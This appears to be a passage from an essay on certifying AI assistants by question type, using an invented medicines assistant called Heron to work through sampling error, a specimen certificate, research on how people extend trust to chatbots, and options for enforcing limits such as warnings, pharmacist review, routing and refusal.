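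Giving the old and new versions the same questions makes it easier to see whether an update did harm. In Miller's hypothetical comparison of two models on 5,000 maths questions, this reduces the standard error of the difference from about 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points.

Frequent retesting gives a poor system more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer submits a new version every month, each with a true error rate just above the limit. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 46%. This is another reason to publish every result, including failures.

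### A specimen certificate

For Heron's certificate, the assessor asked 1,000 questions of each type. The four upper limits hold jointly with 95% confidence, so each is calculated at 98.75% confidence. Heron made five serious errors in 900 answers about children's doses, or about 0.6%. That is below the 1% standard, but the true rate could be as high as 1.4%, so Heron doesn't pass on that type.

| Certificate | Heron (an invented assistant) |
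|---|---|
| Version | Heron 2.3, as configured on 2 November 2026 |
| Tools | National medicines database on; web search off; memory of earlier conversations off |
| Users | Adults in the UK without medical training, writing in English |
| Standard | Serious errors in no more than 1% of answers; no more than 15% of questions declined |
| Questions | Random sample of users' questions from September and October 2026, one per user, in their original wording |
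| Marking | Two pharmacists marked every answer separately, and a third settled disagreements |
| Serious error | Following the answer could lead to hospital treatment or lasting harm |
| Minor error | Any other factual mistake or missing warning |
| Not covered | Pregnancy, injected medicines, photographs, other languages, and any type not listed below |

| Question type | Declined | Answered | Minor errors | Serious errors | Upper limit on serious errors | Result |
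|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses | 4% | 960 | 11 | 2 | 0.8% | Certified |
| Interactions between two medicines | 7% | 930 | 16 | 1 | 0.7% | Certified |
| Side effects | 2% | 980 | 21 | 0 | 0.4% | Certified |
| Children's doses | 10% | 900 | 14 | 5 | 1.4% | Not certified |

| Further terms | |
|---|---|
| Serious errors found | Adult doses: two answers above the daily maximum. Interactions: one missed risk of bleeding. Children's doses: four adult doses, and one confusion of milligrams with millilitres. |
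| Earlier attempts | Heron 2.2 failed on adult doses and children's doses in June 2026 |
| Quick check needed | New wording in the standing instructions, or a routine update to the medicines database |
| Ends at once | A new model, a new tool, a change to the filters or routing, or any failed quick check |
| Expires | 1 December 2027 at the latest |

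## Deployment guidance and whether people follow it

A certificate helps only if it changes which questions people ask an assistant or what they do with the answers, since it can't improve the answers themselves. System A in the earlier example was right on 96% of coding questions and 70% of medical ones, so someone who asked it 50 of each would get 83 right answers. If a certificate persuaded this person to take 40 of the medical questions elsewhere, A would get 55 of the remaining 60 right, or about 92%. The person would avoid 12 wrong answers but lose 28 right ones, so switching is worthwhile only if the other source is right on more than 70% of those 40 questions.

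### How people extend trust from one question to another

Without a certificate, people have to judge where an assistant is reliable from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this inference the *human generalization function*. They imagined a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users who see it do arithmetic may trust it with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus. They could then get worse results than with a weaker model that can do only arithmetic, if they use the weaker model only for arithmetic.

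In one survey, respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it. They collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks. A program trained on these responses predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

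Vafa and colleagues then used the program to estimate what people would expect of eight real models. GPT-4 matched those expectations best if users relied on a model whenever they were at least 50% sure of it, and worst if they had to be 99% sure. The second result is weak evidence that better models mislead people more, although it is often repeated as a warning of this. At the 99% level, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations were also the program's predictions, and all eight models are now old.

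Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested the same idea on 240 people. Each participant did three tasks in random order, with ten questions per task and the same simulated assistant throughout. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant do it, and then saw the correct answer.

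Participants who ended one task believing the assistant was 10 points more accurate began the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, so they would be slow to correct a mistaken first impression.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so success at one task is some evidence about the next. Carrying over three points in ten may be about right for someone who knows nothing else about the assistant.

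People may not be able to correct themselves if they can't see the right answer. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos on three topics, one topic per round. Some had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds, then began giving wrong answers in the third without warning. When these participants had not watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to around 20%. Because the assistant never gave wrong answers in the first round, the experiment can't show whether the two helpful rounds made people more trusting or whether they would have believed it from the start.

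### What people think an assistant knows

People's trust varies somewhat by topic. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, each of whom rated their trust in chatbots on two of six topics. The share who trusted chatbots at least somewhat was 71% for public services, 70% for climate change, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections, but only 38% for personal relationships. Like Savolainen's interviews, the survey measured credibility. It suggests that people distinguish facts from personal advice much more than they distinguish one factual subject from another, so they might learn something new from a label that separated law from medicine.

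Regular users' odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times other people's. But stated trust differs from reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), over-reliance varied little with how often people used AI, ranging from 27% to 30% across groups.

People are also poor at spotting which answers are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. With ordinary explanations, participants gave a higher estimate to a right answer than to a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

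Steyvers and colleagues simulated wording that matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for doubtful answers, by keeping only the judgments for which the wording happened to match. The gap narrowed, but the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning helps people in this position only if it also directs them to a better source.

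*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent experiment on labels. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question on gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol five times the correct dose. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, or icons for the sources.

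Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, giving those marked as high-confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was equally small, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63. Participants were slightly more sceptical about medicine than about the other two subjects, whichever label they saw.

The labels had no detectable effect on trust once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This finding has limited relevance to certificates, because a parent who asks about a dose at home is never told whether the answer was correct. It is more worrying that eight users disagreed in interviews about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as agreement with a source, and one as a sign that the system had already checked the answer. People could easily misread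 "certified for adult doses" in the same way, as a promise that somebody had checked the dose on the screen.

### Telling people where a system fails

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why labels by topic should help, because a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if nobody can see where it fails. But there doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which people used a chatbot and were told its measured accuracy on each topic. The studies above all tested something else, such as confidence in single answers.

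The closest test is older and did not involve chatbots. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. A third worked alone, a third had help from an AI system, and the rest had the same help plus a label on two kinds of case where the system did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The system was right on 95% of the unlabelled cases, and on 40% and 20% of the two labelled kinds.

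People who had the labels scored about 14 points higher on reviews than people working alone and about 8 points higher on birds, but no higher on satellite images. Their overall scores were not significantly higher in any of the three jobs than those of people who had the AI system without labels. Each group had only 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

The labels clearly helped people tell two species of woodpecker apart, because they could see the difference for themselves once they stopped deferring to the system. The labels made no significant difference on the labelled reviews. This is odd because a review is either real or fake, so anyone told that the system was right 20% of the time could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Participants seem not to have worked this out, or not to have believed the number. A deployer would be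 wise to tell people what to do instead of expecting them to act on a percentage.

Cabrera and colleagues also attached each label to the right case automatically. With a real assistant, software, staff or users would have to match labels to cases.

### Ways to apply a limit

| Means | What must recognise the question type | Mixed questions | Users with no better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | The user | The user must decide which part the notice concerns | They still get an answer |
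| Triggered warning | Software, before the answer appears | One uncertified part triggers a warning on the whole answer | They get an answer and advice they may be unable to follow |
| Human review | Software or staff | The reviewer may need a colleague from another field | They get a checked answer, but later |
| Routing to another system | Software, before either system answers | Each system may be weak on a different part | They get an answer if the other system covers the question |
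| Refusal | Software | The user may also lose the part the system could answer | They get nothing |

A standing notice is the easiest form of guidance to provide and probably the least effective. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users who were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But these warnings did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

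A small effect is still possible, because the estimates for how strongly people felt they were in the right allow a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Advice about a quarrel also differs from advice about a dose, because people can look up a dose. Still, anyone who expects a short disclaimer to keep users to the certified topics should test it first.

A warning triggered by the question can be more specific, but its value depends on how accurately software sorts the questions. Suppose Heron, the imaginary medicines assistant, receives 1,000 questions, of which 50 are about children's doses. The software recognises 45 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 950, or about 29. Users see about 74 warnings, of which 45 are correct, and five questions about children's doses get no warning. If the software flagged more questions to catch those five, more users would see pointless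 warnings and might learn to ignore all warnings.

Human review doesn't depend on users following guidance. At five minutes an answer, a pharmacist could check all 74 in about six hours. But the five unflagged answers would still go out unchecked, and a reviewer who sees mostly good answers may start approving them without much thought. Routing questions to a second system is faster, but that system must have passed testing on the type of question it receives.

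Refusal is the firmest limit, but it also withholds the most valid answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. It would then answer fewer than 400 out of 1,000 questions.

Refusing a whole question type can increase harm. In its audit, Heron made serious errors in about six per thousand of its answers on children's doses. If it refused all such questions, and half the parents asked a pharmacist (2 serious errors per thousand) while the other half guessed (30 per thousand), there would be 16 serious errors per thousand instead of six. On these invented figures, refusal does more harm than good if more than about one parent in seven guesses. For people who have nowhere else to go, review is much better than refusal,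 provided the answer arrives in time.

Deployers need to set a rule in advance for questions that span more than one type. If a pregnant woman asks how much paracetamol she can take, her question involves both adult dosing, which Heron's certificate covers, and pregnancy, which it doesn't. The safe rule is to apply the strictest limit on any part to the whole question, because the certified part of the answer may be wrong for her.

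### Guidance that already varies by task

Some developers and public bodies already set limits by type of question. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 listed law, healthcare, insurance and finance among its high-risk uses. A business that used Claude to advise the public in these fields had to have a qualified professional review the advice first, and had to disclose that it was using AI. Advice on sleep, stress, nutrition and exercise did not count as healthcare. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

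In guidance from the same month, the judiciary of England and Wales told judges that AI could be useful for summarising text, preparing presentations and administrative work. It recommended against using AI for legal analysis, or for research to find new information that the judge could not verify independently. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on software that writes up consultations also distinguishes between tasks. A product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise what was said probably is.

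These rules divide tasks mainly by how much harm an error could do and whether the user could catch it. They don't depend on the measured error rate of a specific version, so the same rules would apply to two assistants even if one were ten times as accurate as the other. Certificates by question type could supply that rate, and a hospital might then stop reviewing some answers and keep reviewing others. But people don't always follow such rules. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented, although lawyers already had a professional duty to check their citations.

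### Instructions for deploying Heron

Suppose a British pharmacy chain wants to put Heron 2.3 on its website. The specimen certificate could become these instructions:

| Instruction | Details |
|---|---|
| Permitted without review | Adult doses, side effects, and interactions between two medicines, for UK adults without medical training who write in English |
| Settings | National medicines database on; web search and memory of earlier conversations off |
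| Needs review | Children's doses: a pharmacist approves each answer before the parent sees it. If none is free, the page gives a telephone number for one who is. |
| Excluded | Pregnancy, injected medicines, photographs, other languages and anything not listed above. The page directs the user to a pharmacist, or to emergency services for a suspected overdose. |
| Mixed or unclear questions | Ask who the medicine is for, then apply the strictest rule that fits |
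| Log, with users' consent | Question, answer, version, assigned type, refusals, reviewers' corrections and complaints |
| Monthly check | Pharmacists mark a random 300 answers of each permitted type and look for questions that the software put in the wrong type |
| Suspend one type | Four or more serious errors in its monthly sample, or any answer that leads to serious harm |
| Suspend everything | A new model or tool, an untested change to filters or routing, a failed quick check, or the end of the certificate on 1 December 2027 |

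Adding sorting software changes the routing, so the assessor has to test Heron with that software before the launch.

The limit of four errors is a compromise. In the audit, Heron made serious errors in about 0.2% of its answers on adult doses. At that rate, a sample of 300 would reach the limit in only about one month in 300, so the chain would rarely suspend a good system. If the rate rose to 3%, the sample would reach the limit in 98% of months. But if the rate rose to just over the 1% standard, this would happen in only about one month in three, so the pharmacists should also add up the results over several months. Marking 900 answers a month would take about 75 hours, and the chain should include the cost of that time before deciding that Heron is cheaper than a telephone line.

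### Whether a certificate spreads trust too far

A certificate for adult doses might make people trust Heron on pregnancy, or even on tenancy law. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues allows a rough estimate of this effect. If a certificate worked like experience and raised people's estimate of Heron's accuracy on adult doses by 10 points, their estimate for another subject would rise by about 3. In the experiment, a rise of that size was associated with roughly 5% higher odds of letting the assistant answer. The effect is modest for one person but could matter across millions of users.

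Cabrera and colleagues similarly concluded that people relied more on the system for unlabelled cases when other cases carried a warning. On the unlabelled reviews, people who had the system with labels beat those working alone by about 20 points, compared with about 13 points for people who had the system without labels. The paper doesn't show that this difference is more than chance. The extra reliance would have been useful in that experiment, because the system was right on 95% of the unlabelled cases. On a real certificate, a missing label may mean that nobody has tested the subject, so the certificate and the website should say "not tested" wherever that is true.

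A certificate for adult doses unintentionally raises people's trust in the system on other subjects, though probably by only a fraction as much as on adult doses. This objection is at least as strong against a general rating, which encourages people to apply the same grade to every subject, including those where the system is weak.

Publishing failures might keep people from extending their trust to questions a system answers badly, but it could also make them distrust it on questions it answers well. Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones, so a prominent "not certified" for children's doses might discourage some adults from asking about their own, even though Heron does well on those.

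Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly gives people no label, a general grade or results by topic, then lets them ask about subjects where the assistant passed, failed or was never tested. They would count how often people followed wrong answers, rejected right ones or went to another source. If labels by topic reduced the share of people who followed a wrong answer from 40% to 30%, a study with about 360 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
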